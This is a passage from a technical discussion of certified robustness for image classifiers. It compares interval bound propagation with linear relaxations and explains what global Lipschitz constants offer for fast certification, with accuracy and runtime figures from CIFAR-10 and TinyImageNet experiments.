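A tighter certificate could add little to the certified accuracy of these networks. The AD-CERT network for 2/255 has 68.39% accuracy under attack, so at most 3.3% of the images can be correct and stable but uncertified. At 8/255 the limit is 0.9%. A tighter certificate could add much more for the teachers. AD-CERT's teacher for 2/255 has 72.41% accuracy under attack, but the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma's verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 images for a similar teacher.

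### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Both 2026 papers report that networks trained with linear relaxations consistently do worse than networks trained with plain intervals, even though linear relaxations are tighter. The usual explanation is that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth, and even discontinuous, as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimize with gradient descent.

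Intervals succeed even though they can be as loose as K3, which is far worse than the converted norm product on random networks. Interval training removes much of this looseness. The AD-CERT paper cites work by Mao and colleagues showing that it tightens the propagated intervals, while training without intervals does not.

This adaptation still lowers clean accuracy, which is 67.49% for IBP alone at 2/255. Giving the interval loss less weight recovers some of the lost accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the AD-CERT experiments varied α from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval loss was too weak to keep the network verifiable.

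### What a global constant is still good for

A global Lipschitz constant has to be computed only once for each network. Solving the SDPs for Raghunathan and colleagues' network, which has one hidden layer, took about eight hours, but certifying a new image then requires only a forward pass and a comparison of each margin with its bound. GloRo certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. Kolter and Wong's method took 2,516 seconds on a network of the same size, and randomised smoothing took over ten hours. De Palma allows the branch-and-bound verifier up to 600 seconds per image.

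A global constant is practical for inputs that arrive while a system is running. It also gives a radius for each input, whereas a verifier checks robustness at one chosen ε and has to run again for another.

A global Lipschitz constant can also support a guarantee about all inputs. Leino and colleagues prove that if a network declines to predict whenever its certified radius is below ε/2, it never assigns different classes to two inputs within distance ε of each other, although it may decline on one or both. Verifying the images in a test set cannot establish this, because it covers only inputs near those images.

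The global constant can still reduce computation when a more accurate certificate is available. Huang and colleagues' global bound certified 51.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and another 35.2% were either misclassified or successfully attacked. Only the remaining 13.8% needed the slower local bound.
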